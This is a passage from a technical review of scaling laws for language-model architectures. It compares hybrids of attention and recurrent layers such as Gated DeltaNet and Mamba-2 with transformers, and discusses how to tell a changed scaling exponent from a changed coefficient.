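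*Mamba-3* (2026) reports that its own design achieves lower perplexity than both rivals at 1.5 billion parameters. It also shows that such rankings can depend on the size of the state, which affects both loss and generation speed. There is no single natural way to match state sizes between Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, because they divide their states among heads differently. The paper tests several state sizes for each, holding the parameter count at 440 million. A comparison that matches parameters and compute but not state size can favour the design with the larger state.

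## How hybrids of attention and recurrence scale

In a hybrid model, the attention layers can look up any earlier token exactly, so the recurrent layers don't have to fit every useful detail into their state. The largest openly released models with recurrent layers are hybrids. The best evidence on how hybrids scale comes from three studies that trained them alongside transformers.

### Three recurrent layers for each attention layer

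The usual pattern repeats a group of four layers, three recurrent and one with attention. Olmo Hybrid and recent Qwen and Kimi models all follow it, and their recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet or a close relative. For each token, a Gated DeltaNet layer computes a query, a key and a value, as attention does. It also computes two numbers between 0 and 1, a forget gate f_t and a write strength w_t. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) sets out the update in four steps:

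1. Fade the old state: S' = f_t × S_(t−1).
2. Look up the value u_t that S' holds under the new key, and compute the error e_t = v_t − u_t.
3. Write part of the error into the state: S_t = S' + w_t × e_tᵀk_t.
4. Read the state with the query.

Suppose the state holds 4 under some key, the new value for the same key is 2, f_t is 0.9 and w_t is 0.5. The old value fades to 3.6, so the error is 2 − 3.6 = −1.6, and adding half of it leaves 2.8 in the state. Plain linear attention would add the two values and hold 6. Gated DeltaNet corrects an entry when its key comes up again, much as RWKV-7 does with its removal step.

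The variants differ slightly. Kimi Delta Attention gives each channel its own forget factor, while Gated DeltaNet has one per head. Olmo Hybrid doubles the strength of removal, so an update can reverse the sign of stored content as well as erase it.

A quarter of the layers in such a hybrid still compare each token with all the earlier ones, so the model does not run in linear time. Those layers also use nearly all the memory on long texts. In Olmo Hybrid, one Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 550,000 numbers, as many as a standard attention layer of that size stores for the keys and values of 68 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the attention layer stores 485 times as much as the Gated DeltaNet layer.

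### The Olmo Hybrid scaling study

Merrill and colleagues fitted scaling laws to a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid with the 3:1 pattern, in addition to the transformer law that they checked on the two Olmo 3 models. All three architectures had the same seven size classes, five token budgets per size, text, optimizer settings and batch-size rule. The loss was an average over 11 held-out collections of text.

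The architectures in each size class have the same number of layers, heads and channels, so their parameter counts differ. For example, the hybrid in the 760-million class has 948 million parameters. The fits use the exact counts, so this should not distort the scaling laws, but it affects any direct comparison within a size class.

With all five constants free, the Chinchilla equation fits each architecture closely. The last two columns follow from the published exponents:

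| Architecture | α | β | γ | Exponent for optimal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 | 0.46 |
| 3:1 hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 | 0.49 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 | 0.55 |

The uncertainty in these fits is large, and Merrill and colleagues call the architectures' scaling exponents statistically indistinguishable. In the point estimates, the transformer's reducible loss falls fastest with compute, and the recurrent model's optimal size grows fastest.

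They therefore refitted the laws with both exponents fixed at 0.22, the average of the six values in the table. The data coefficient B was then 94.9 for the transformer (95% interval 88.7 to 102.0) and 83.7 for the hybrid (80.2 to 87.1). The size coefficient A was 71.8 for the transformer and 70.1 for the hybrid, too close to tell apart. They conclude that the hybrid's main advantage is that it learns more from each token.

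This reading is reasonable, but the intervals are narrow partly because the second fit treats the exponents as known. Each architecture also still has its own irreducible loss E, and there is no check with a shared value.

### What a lower data coefficient saves

The *Olmo Hybrid* paper explains the coefficients by saying that a coefficient k times smaller lets a model reach the same loss with k times fewer resources. That would make the hybrid's lower B worth only 13%, since 94.9/83.7 is 1.134. The rule is wrong unless the exponent is 1. Suppose one architecture trains on D₁ tokens with coefficient B, and another of the same size trains on D₂ tokens with coefficient B/k. Their data penalties are equal when

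B/D₁^β = (B/k)/D₂^β

which gives

D₁/D₂ = k^(1/β)

With β = 0.22, the saving is 1.134^(1/0.22), or about 1.8. The hybrid would need a little more than half the transformer's tokens. A small exponent turns a modest difference in the coefficient into a large difference in data, just as it turned small errors in loss into large errors in compute. (The mistake is only in the paper's explanation. Its projections invert the fitted law correctly.)

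The hybrid also uses 1.8 times less compute along the compute-optimal path. If it keeps the transformer's size and trains on fewer tokens until the data penalties match, both penalties equal the transformer's. The balance αA/N^α = βB/D^β therefore still holds, so the smaller run is also compute-optimal. By the 6ND rule, compute at a fixed model size falls by the same factor as the number of tokens.

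The uncertainty grows by the same power. If the two estimates of B are independent, their intervals give a saving between about 1.2 and 2.6. The true range is probably wider, as with the study's other bootstrap intervals.

### Whether the saving grows with scale

Merrill and colleagues also project that the hybrid's token saving rises with model size, from about 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.68 at 7 billion and 1.89 at 70 billion. If the two architectures shared E, A and both exponents, the saving would be the same at every size. The projected growth comes from fitting these values separately for each architecture, and the data are not sufficient to distinguish the exponents of the two fits.

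The figure of 1.89 is also a poor guide to a normal 70-billion-parameter training run. The projection fixes the loss at 2.474 nats, the lowest that any of the small models reached, and estimates how many tokens a model of each size would need to reach it. By the shared-exponent fit, a transformer with 70 billion parameters would need only about 8 billion tokens, or one token for every nine parameters, and nobody trains a model that way.

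In a separate projection where both model size and data can vary, the hybrid's compute saving grows as the target loss falls. The transformer has the higher γ in the table of exponents, which on its own would shrink the hybrid's lead. The lead can grow only if the hybrid's fit has a lower E, but Merrill and colleagues report that the differences in E are inconclusive.

At 10^22 FLOPs, about ten times the compute of the largest fitted run, the free fits predict a loss of 2.267 nats for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 nats in the hybrid's favor to 0.06 in the transformer's. Based on the transformer's fitted constants, the transformer would need 1.8 times the compute to match the hybrid, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 8 times.

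Another measure from the same runs suggests a shrinking lead. Merrill and colleagues computed the models' loss on mathematics, code and question-answering text in bits per byte, which does not depend on the tokenizer:

| Size class | Transformer | Pure Gated DeltaNet | 3:1 hybrid | Hybrid's lead over the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.155 | 1.080 | 1.077 | 0.078 |
| 190 million | 0.950 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.059 |
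| 760 million | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.030 |
| 1 billion | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.669 | 0.013 |

Compute grows roughly 280-fold from the first row to the last. If the laws shared their exponents and E, the lead should have fallen by about half, but it fell by five sixths. This evidence is weak because each cell has only one run and the parameter counts differ, but it is hard to reconcile with a saving that grows steadily.

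In the table, pure Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network without any attention, beat the transformer in all seven size classes, and at small sizes its lead was nearly as large as the hybrid's. The choice of recurrent layer mattered a great deal. With Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet, the 1-billion-class models scored 0.718 without attention and 0.698 as a hybrid, both worse than the transformer.

### The 7-billion-parameter comparison

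Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid 7B on 5.5 trillion tokens with nearly the same recipe as Olmo 3 7B, using about 240 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The hybrid law predicted a loss of 2.142 nats, and the measured loss was 2.136, an error of 0.28%.

The error for Olmo 3 7B was also 0.28%, but in the other direction. The transformer did slightly worse than its law predicted, and the hybrid did slightly better. The laws predicted a gap of about 0.022 nats between them, roughly a third less than the measured gap of about 0.034. Although both architectures were trained with one recipe, their forecasting errors added up rather than cancelling, so a comparison based on the two laws was less accurate than either forecast.

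The direct comparison is more informative than the projections. On Common Crawl, a collection of web text, Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, so the transformer needed 1.54 times as many. The hybrid has slightly more parameters (7.0 billion, compared with 6.8 billion), so the transformer needed about 1.5 times as much compute. The hybrid also trained at least as fast in early speed tests, so it should also save chip time.

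This result holds against a modern baseline. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and Gated DeltaNet replaced those layers. This limit had already removed much of the attention compute that counted against the transformer baseline in the xLSTM study.

The exact saving is less certain, because it comes from one run of each architecture, with a few small changes to the training configuration, and may depend on the text. By the shared-exponent law, a transformer of this size would need about three times as many tokens to close the 0.034-nat gap in average loss over the 11 collections, which is twice the saving on Common Crawl. A factor of 1.5 is safer to quote because it was measured without a fitted law.

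### Meta's comparison with Mamba-2

Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, compared two ways of building a hybrid at Meta. The first version of their study dates from October 2025. One design alternates whole layers of attention and Mamba-2. The other splits some layers internally, so that half the heads use attention and half use Mamba-2. Both have about one layer with attention for every five pure Mamba-2 layers. The models below have about 1 billion parameters and read texts of 8,192 tokens:

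| Architecture | Loss after 60 billion tokens | Loss at 4.5 × 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 2.750 |
| Transformer with mostly sliding-window layers | 2.741 | 2.724 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.758 | 2.736 |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.735 | 2.716 |
| Hybrid, split layers | 2.728 | 2.709 |

At equal compute, the alternating hybrid's loss is 0.034 nats lower than the standard transformer's. More than half of that lead comes from the hybrid's layers using less compute per token, which let it train on 73 billion tokens instead of the transformer's 60 billion. The extra tokens lowered the hybrid's loss by 0.019 nats. At that rate, lowering loss by the full 0.034 nats would take about 1.4 times the compute.

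This hybrid leads the sliding-window transformer by only 0.008 nats, equivalent to about 1.1 times the compute, and a different random seed could produce a gap that small. The split design leads by 0.015 nats. A developer could get most of this hybrid's improvement in loss by instead limiting how far back most attention layers look. Olmo Hybrid's larger lead over a sliding-window model may come from its better recurrent layer.

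Bae and colleagues also compared hybrids at 350 million parameters, again after 60 billion tokens. This offers a rough check on the claim that the advantage lies in the data coefficient. With the amount of text fixed, a lower B should give the same lead at both sizes, whereas a lower A should give a lead that shrinks as the model grows:

| Attention layers to Mamba-2 layers | Lead over transformer, 350 million | Lead over transformer, 1 billion |
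|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| 1:3 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| 1:5 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 1:12 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

The lead shrinks in every row, mostly by about the amount that a lower A would produce. But all four hybrids are compared with the same two transformer runs, so these aren't four independent confirmations. If the transformer with 1 billion parameters did slightly better than usual by chance, the whole column would shift. The Meta results therefore don't settle which coefficient changes, and Mamba-2 may also behave differently from Gated DeltaNet.

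The scaling analysis used models of 100 million, 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained at five compute budgets from 2 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^20 FLOPs. Mamba-2 did best with larger models and less text, the transformer did best with about 20 tokens per parameter, and the hybrids fell in between. This order matches the optimal-size exponents in the Olmo study and the larger compute-optimal models that Beck and colleagues found for xLSTM. But each model size is about three times the last, and loss changes little near the optimum, so the experiment locates the optimum only roughly. The twentyfold range of compute is also narrow for estimating how fast the optimum shifts as compute grows.

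The Meta researchers found the lowest loss with equal numbers of attention and Mamba-2 layers, but recommend about one attention layer for every five Mamba-2 layers as a compromise between loss and speed. Merrill and colleagues got their best results at 1 billion parameters with one attention layer in four, but one in two and one in eight were nearly as good. The exact ratio seems to matter much less than having some layers of each kind. Placement also has some effect, since attention in the very first layers made the Meta hybrids clearly worse.

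### Kimi Linear

In *Kimi Linear*, the developers of the Kimi models (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared how mixture-of-experts models scale with full attention and with a 3:1 hybrid based on Kimi Delta Attention. The experiments cover five model sizes, from 653 million active parameters trained on 38.8 billion tokens to 1.7 billion active parameters trained on 128 billion tokens. The hybrid needed less compute than full attention to reach the same loss.

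Zhang and colleagues searched for the best hyperparameters for full attention at each size and reused them unchanged for the hybrid. This favored the baseline, unlike many comparisons by the inventors of an architecture, so the hybrid's advantage may be larger than measured. The best hyperparameters may change with the architecture. The Qwen team, for instance, found that its latest architecture, combined with a new optimizer, worked best with a higher learning rate and a larger batch size than the previous generation.

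The five runs can show that one curve lies below the other, but they cannot separate A from B or determine an exponent precisely. This is because the ratio of tokens to active parameters is nearly constant, between 59 and 78, and compute, estimated as 6N_aD, rises only about ninefold from the smallest run to the largest.

In an ablation at the smallest size, with the same compute budget, the hybrid had a perplexity of 5.65 on held-out text and full attention had 5.77, a difference of 0.021 nats. A hybrid with one attention layer in 16 did worse than full attention on this text, at 5.82. These models process only 4,096 tokens at a time, so the compute saved on attention can explain little of the first hybrid's lead.

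Adding experts may also change how much a hybrid gains. When Bae and colleagues gave their 1-billion-parameter models eight experts per layer plus a shared one, the alternating hybrid's lead over the transformer after 60 billion tokens fell from 0.015 nats to 0.003. However, the transformer had more layers, and so had 3.79 billion total parameters to the hybrid's 3.25 billion. These experiments therefore don't settle whether a multiplier from dense models applies to large mixture-of-experts hybrids.

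### The largest released hybrids

Hybrids are now far larger than the models in these studies. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use full attention, and calls the model the largest open-weight release as of July 2026. Qwen's hybrids include a flagship with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and its successor, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active.

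These models show that developers can train hybrids at very large scale and get strong results, but they don't test a scaling law for hybrids. That would require either a loss forecast from smaller hybrids or a transformer trained on the same data with the same recipe, and a released model normally comes with neither.

Kimi K3's published efficiency gain, for example, does not isolate the effect of its hybrid attention layers. Its developers report about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, Kimi K2, and credit the combination of these layers, new connections between layers, sparser experts, and better data and training recipes. If the hybrid layers alone improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5, as at 7 billion parameters in the Olmo comparison, the other changes would account for a factor of about 1.7. If the hybrid layers contributed nothing, the other changes would account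 for the full 2.5.

Changes other than the switch to a hybrid can greatly reduce training compute. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used about one ninth of its predecessor's training compute, yet it scored higher on eight of 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the rest. Both models combine Gated DeltaNet with attention, so the switch to a hybrid cannot explain the saving.

The Qwen team ran a matched experiment at a smaller size. It trained three models, each with 25 billion parameters (3 billion active), on 480 billion tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.2% for a sliding-window version and 49.9% for full attention. This experiment isolates the effect of architecture much better than any comparison between releases. But it gives benchmark scores at only one scale, and fitting a scaling law requires losses at several. The cheapest useful addition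 would be to train a series of small transformers and hybrids with the recipe of a planned large hybrid, and to register a loss forecast before the large run starts.

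## How to tell a changed exponent from a changed coefficient

The hybrid studies did not settle whether a hybrid saves the same fraction of compute as models grow. That depends on whether the new architecture changes the coefficient or the exponent of the scaling law. A lower coefficient saves the same fraction at every scale, while a higher exponent saves a larger fraction as scale increases. The two are hard to distinguish in small experiments, and several common mistakes make one look like the other.

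### What each change does to the compute multiplier

Suppose that an old architecture has a reducible loss of K₁/C^γ₁ and a new one K₂/C^γ₂, with the same irreducible loss E. If the new one trains with compute C, the old one needs some larger amount C₁ to match it, where

K₁/C₁^γ₁ = K₂/C^γ₂

Solving for C₁ and dividing by C gives the compute multiplier:

C₁/C = (K₁/K₂)^(1/γ₁) × C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

With equal exponents, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is constant. With different exponents, the multiplier is itself a power of compute.

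In an invented example, the old architecture has a reducible loss of 1.5 nats at the start and an exponent of 0.15. Two rivals both begin with a multiplier of 1.5. One has a coefficient 6% lower and the same exponent. The other has the same lower coefficient and an exponent of 0.165:

| Compute, relative to the start | Old architecture, reducible loss | Lower coefficient only | Higher exponent too | Multiplier, lower coefficient only | Multiplier, higher exponent too |
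|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.411 | 1.411 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.752 | 0.707 | 0.660 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.377 | 0.355 | 0.309 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.189 | 0.178 | 0.144 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The gap in loss between the old architecture and each of its two rivals, measured in nats, shrinks from start to end, so a shrinking gap does not mean that an advantage is fading.

The multiplier doubles whenever compute grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), where r = γ₂/γ₁ − 1 is the relative difference between the exponents. This factor is about a thousand when r = 10%, as here, and about a million when r = 5%, which is far more than most scaling experiments cover.

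### How a wrong irreducible loss imitates a changed exponent

To estimate an exponent, researchers usually subtract an assumed E from each loss and measure the slope on logarithmic axes. If the assumed E is too high by δ and the true reducible loss is R, the slope becomes

apparent exponent = γ × R/(R − δ)

The distortion is larger when R is smaller. If the estimate of E is too high, the curve of the architecture with the lower loss therefore looks steeper, even if the true exponents are equal.

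The old architecture and the rival that differs only in its coefficient both have a true exponent of 0.15. Suppose that their true E is 1.8 nats and that a researcher measures them at 1,000 and 100,000 times the starting compute:

| E assumed for the old one | E assumed for the rival | Exponent of the old one | Exponent of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.207 | 0.212 |
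| 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| 1.80 | 1.75 | 0.150 | 0.131 |

An error in E shared by both architectures changes both fitted exponents a lot but creates only a small gap between them. An error of 0.05 nats in only one architecture's E creates a much larger gap. In the last row, the rival's fitted exponent is 13% lower than the old architecture's, although the true exponents are equal.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the multiplier directly off the measured curves, which requires no value for E. In the example, the multiplier is 1.5 at every loss.

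A rising multiplier can still have other causes. One architecture may have a higher loss floor, or its training settings may get worse with scale. A bad split between parameters and data also makes the multiplier rise. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute a transformer needs under the split Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020, relative to the best split, assuming the original Chinchilla constants are correct. The multiplier is 1.2 at 10^20 FLOPs, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. Both runs use the same architecture, so no exponent in the loss formula has changed.

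### LSTMs and transformers

The oldest evidence for a changed exponent comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text. The LSTMs fell behind late in the 1,024-token context. This weakness could lower the exponent, because larger transformers gained more from each additional stretch of earlier text, and larger LSTMs may not. But the comparison plots loss against parameters instead of compute. The fitted laws also have no term for irreducible loss, so the result could reflect either a lower exponent or a higher floor.

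Gundlach and colleagues made the comparison in compute. They trained both architectures on web text and fitted the lowest losses from 10^16 FLOPs upwards, with E fixed at 1.9 nats:

- Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2/C^0.093
- LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7/C^0.067

The LSTM's compute multiplier is 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 nats (5.3 nats total) and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5 nats (4.4 nats total). These total losses are very high because the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

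Because the losses are high, an error in E matters little here. If the true E were 1.7 and the exponents were equal, subtracting 1.9 would make the transformer's exponent look only 1% or 2% higher than the LSTM's. The measured difference is 39%. A higher floor for the LSTM also seems unlikely. Its floor would have to be about 2.8 nats for it to have the transformer's exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted E separately for each architecture, allowing values from 1.3 to 2.2, the result was near 1.9 every time rather than at the upper limit.

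The design of the experiment is a bigger concern. The transformers grew from 2 to 16 layers as they got wider, while every LSTM in the comparison had one layer. Gundlach and colleagues did test two-layer LSTMs, which had higher losses at every size and a lower exponent, but the main comparison still doesn't separate the effect of recurrence from that of depth. The models also differ in how much of the network is output layer. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the table of token vectors, which is also the output layer, holds 94% of the parameters in the largest LSTM and 44% in the largest transformer. An exponent measured on networks that are almost entirely output layer may not apply to larger networks.

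The LSTM's training was also restricted. Texts were 128 tokens long, and training traced errors back through at most 32 tokens. The LSTM could carry information further than that, but it got no direct training signal for doing so. The transformer could attend to all earlier tokens. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture at 11 widths, but they found little published guidance on scaling LSTMs and accept that better settings could narrow the gap.

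The figure of 29 also seems to depend on extrapolation. According to the published fit, the LSTM reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 at about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10^17 FLOPs by the 6ND rule.

Projections to large scale are much more uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, replacing LSTMs with early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Later improvements bring the total to 3,360. If the gap between the exponents is changed by up to 25% in either direction, with the loss at 10^16 FLOPs held fixed, that total ranges from 485 to 35,860.

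The experiment is decent evidence that this kind of LSTM scales worse than a transformer, but weak evidence about RWKV, which stacks many layers and trains on whole passages in parallel.

### Growing a transformer during training

Chen and colleagues looked for a changed exponent within the transformer family. They published their results in September 2026. They divided each network's layers into a beginning, a middle and an end, and tested two changes:

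- **Boundary operator.** Before each pass through the middle layers, and again before the end layers, the network rescales its running representation of the text and adds back the output of the beginning layers.
- **Growth.** Training starts with two copies of the middle layers. Between halfway and four fifths of the way through, the network duplicates them and continues with four.

In some versions, the copies share one set of weights, which Chen and colleagues call looping or recursion. The loops run over layers, not tokens, so none of the models is recurrent in the way RWKV is.

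All models read passages of 2,048 tokens. For each design, Chen and colleagues trained seven or eight sizes, up to about 10^20 FLOPs, and read the multipliers over a plain transformer off the measured curves:

| Change to the plain transformer | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 |
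| Boundary operator, more layers and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra layers alone give a constant multiplier, as expected if only the coefficient changes, but the other multipliers rise with scale. The fitted exponent is 0.1113 for the plain transformer and 0.1168 for the version with all the changes. On a second collection of text, the exponents are 0.1095 and 0.1146. Sharing weights between the copies reduces the multiplier by a nearly constant factor, about 1.15 in the growing models, so it changes only the coefficient.

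Chen and colleagues tuned their models unusually carefully. For each design, they tuned the basic settings on a small model, found the best token-to-parameter ratio at five budgets, chose when to grow, and fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate with size. Poor tuning can hide the effect or exaggerate it. When they gave the model with the boundary operator the plain transformer's settings, its loss rose by only 0.008 nats at 210 million parameters, but its multiplier stopped growing. A learning rate that did not fall with size made the other designs' multipliers larger, because it hurt the plain transformer's performance most.

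In another control, the models became only wider and kept 11 layers, and the boundary operator's advantage stayed constant. Chen and colleagues explain this with what they call computational depth, the number of layers that meaningfully affect the prediction. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total that keeps getting larger, so later layers change it less. If the share of layers with little effect rises with depth, a design that puts those layers to use gains more as models get deeper. Growing a network during training would reduce a different kind of waste, since the network may not be able to use all its layers early on.

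The effect is small compared with the range of the experiment. If the reducible loss is about 1 nat, the rise from 1.30 to 1.55 amounts to roughly 0.02 nats. Chen and colleagues can probably detect a difference this small, because two runs of the same plain model differed by only about 0.0003 nats. But all the runs used the same batch size of about 524,000 tokens, which gave the smallest plain transformer only about 1,100 updates. Porian and colleagues found that a batch of this size hurts small transformers. If it hurts the designs by different amounts, the measured slopes are slightly wrong.

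A larger run provides little evidence about whether the exponent or the coefficient changed. Chen and colleagues trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters at 1.23 × 10^21 FLOPs, eight times the largest fitted budget. Its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast. They project that its multiplier over a plain transformer is 1.8 at that budget, up from 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs. But that increase corresponds to only about 0.01 nats, which is less than the forecasting error. They also didn't train a plain transformer at the larger budget, which would have been a much better test.

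### When exponents count as the same

The usual view is that architecture changes only the coefficient. Hestness and colleagues reported this in 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues list later work on translation that agrees, but they also cite a study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol (2021) in which transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. The 2017 study is weaker evidence against a changed exponent than it seems, because it measured how error falls with the amount of data. Two architectures can have the same data exponent β but different size exponents α, which would give them different compute exponents.

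Gundlach and colleagues took their transformer and reversed four changes that became standard after 2017, in the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The exponent fell from 0.093 to 0.089. They call this difference minimal and treat the gains from the four changes as independent of scale.

In relative terms, it is about as large as the difference that Chen and colleagues call an improved exponent. The last column follows from the multiplier formula:

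| Comparison | Exponents | Relative difference | Growth of the multiplier over a millionfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and LSTM | 0.093 and 0.067 | 39% | about 210-fold |
| Modern and older transformer | 0.093 and 0.089 | 4.5% | 1.9-fold |
| Growing and plain transformer | 0.1168 and 0.1113 | 4.9% | 2.0-fold |

The two papers therefore disagree more about terminology than about facts. The statistical error in the exponents for the older and newer transformers is below 0.001, so the difference between them is probably not noise in the fit. It could still come from tuning, because Gundlach and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate for each design. For a developer, a 5% difference in the exponent is negligible when compute grows 100-fold, but it amounts to a factor of two when compute grows a million-fold.

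In the rest of the evidence on recurrent models, the fitted exponents for xLSTM, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV also differ from the transformer's by amounts that tuning, compute counting or a wrong estimate of E could explain. A theoretical reason to expect equal exponents would help, and there are several candidates.

### Exponents set by the data

Many theories derive the exponents from the text. A well-known example is the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. As Merrill and colleagues set it out, it has three premises:

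1. Predicting text consists of many separate tasks, each of which a model has either learned or not learned.
2. Each token depends on one task, and the k-th most common task has a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+α).
3. A model learns tasks in order of frequency. Each one takes a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of relevant examples.

After a model has learned the n most common tasks, the share of tokens that depend on unlearned ones is proportional to 1/n^α. A network with N parameters has room for a number of tasks proportional to N, so its size penalty falls as 1/N^α. For the data penalty, task k appears in about D/k^(1+α) tokens, up to a constant. The model can therefore learn tasks up to a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the penalty falls as

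1/D^β, where β = α/(1+α)

Both exponents come from how often each task appears in the text. The architecture affects only how many parameters and examples each task needs, which changes the coefficients A and B.

The link between α and β can be checked against fitted values. For Merrill and colleagues' transformers, α is 0.252, so β should be 0.201, which is close to the fitted value of 0.213. For the refitted Chinchilla law, α is 0.348, so β should be 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. The model also requires β to be smaller than α, which conflicts slightly with the fits in which Merrill and colleagues set both to 0.22.

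Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the second premise is not necessary for a scaling law. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a randomly connected network of about 8,000 points. The loss followed a power law even though no frequency or correlation in the data did. But when they replaced real text with increasingly simplified imitations of it, the size exponent changed steadily, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. The data therefore seem to influence at least one exponent, even if the explanation isn't a power law in the data.

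For a recurrent model, the third premise is the weakest. Suppose rare tasks are harder for RWKV than common ones, perhaps because they more often depend on a detail from much earlier in the text. If the k-th most common task takes parameters in proportion to k^η, then learning n tasks takes parameters in proportion to n^(1+η), and the size exponent falls from α to α/(1+η). With α = 1/3 and η = 0.1, it would be 0.30. Nobody has measured η for any architecture, so this failure of the theory is only a possibility.

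### Expressive power

Merrill and colleagues extended the quantization model to explain why their hybrid learned more from each token. They assume that an architecture can express some tasks compactly but not others. For example, RWKV-7 can track a long series of swaps, but a transformer of fixed depth probably cannot. A model can still approximate a task it cannot express compactly by memorizing common cases, but this may take more parameters, more examples, or both, and may leave a higher loss.

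If a fraction ε of tasks is inexpressible, and this is equally likely for common and rare tasks, the data coefficient is proportional to

(1 − ε) × Δ × T^β + ε × Δ' × T'^β

T is the number of examples needed to learn an expressible task, and Δ is the reduction in loss from learning it. T' and Δ' are the same quantities for an inexpressible task. The exponent is unchanged because removing items at random from a list with power-law frequencies leaves the same power law. Irreducible loss changes only if Δ' is smaller than Δ.

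An example with invented numbers suggests that the size of the effect is plausible. Suppose a transformer cannot express a fifth of the tasks that a hybrid can, and needs ten times as many examples for those tasks. With β = 0.22 and equal reductions in loss, the transformer's data coefficient is 0.8 + 0.2 × 10^0.22 = 1.13 times the hybrid's, which is almost exactly the ratio that Merrill and colleagues measured.

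The argument assumes that ε is the same at every rank. If recurrence mostly helps with rare tasks, the exponent can change, just as it does when rare tasks require more resources. Merrill and colleagues also trained Gated DeltaNet without the option to reverse the sign of stored content. This should make it less expressive, but it scaled almost as well, which doesn't fit the argument well. They suggest that something other than expressive power may explain its advantage, though even the restricted version might be able to express some tasks that transformers cannot. They warn against taking the model's precise coefficients and exponents too seriously.

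### Exponents fixed by general mechanisms

Liu and Gore argued in June 2026 that the exponents depend on neither the details of the text nor those of the architecture. Their formula has one term for each of three mechanisms:

L = E + a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ

Here τ is training time (the sum of the learning rates over all updates), m is the network's width, and ℓ is its number of layers.

- **Training time.** A softmax needs larger and larger scores to produce a sharply peaked distribution. As predictions sharpen, the corrections to the weights shrink as a power of training time, which gives the exponent of one third.
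- **Width.** A network represents more features than it has channels, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. The resulting error falls as one over the width.
- **Depth.** Most transformer layers make similar small corrections. Averaging their errors gives a loss that falls as one over the number of layers.

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. Loss is lowest when width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), and the size penalty then falls as 1/N^(1/3). If training time is proportional to the number of tokens, the data penalty also has an exponent of 1/3, and the compute exponent γ is 1/6.

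The evidence is strongest for training time. When Liu and Gore fitted the training-time exponent freely for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. They regard the Pythia results for width and depth as less conclusive, though the Chinchilla runs fit better. Many compute exponents are well below 1/6 (0.167). Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093, Chen and colleagues got 0.111, and the Olmo fit implies 0.115. Liu and Gore suggest that the exponents depend on the data early in training, when predictions are still vague. That could reconcile these low values with the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to refute with small models.

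The results of Chen and colleagues are a more direct challenge. A better use of layers should lower only the coefficient c, which would give a constant multiplier when width and depth grow in fixed proportion. But the boundary operator's multiplier rose from 1.12 to 1.25, and only when depth increased. Either the depth exponent can change, or the models were too small for the formula to apply, since it is meant for large, well-trained networks.

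### What each theory predicts for RWKV

Not all of Liu and Gore's premises carry over to a recurrent model. The argument about training time should apply to RWKV, at least to the output, because RWKV ends in a softmax over the vocabulary. The argument about width should apply too, since RWKV also represents text in a limited number of channels. The argument about depth is less secure because its evidence comes from transformers. RWKV layers also add small corrections to a running total, but averaging works best when layers do similar jobs, and RWKV's layers may be less alike. In RWKV-4, for example, the last layers keep information for much longer than the first.

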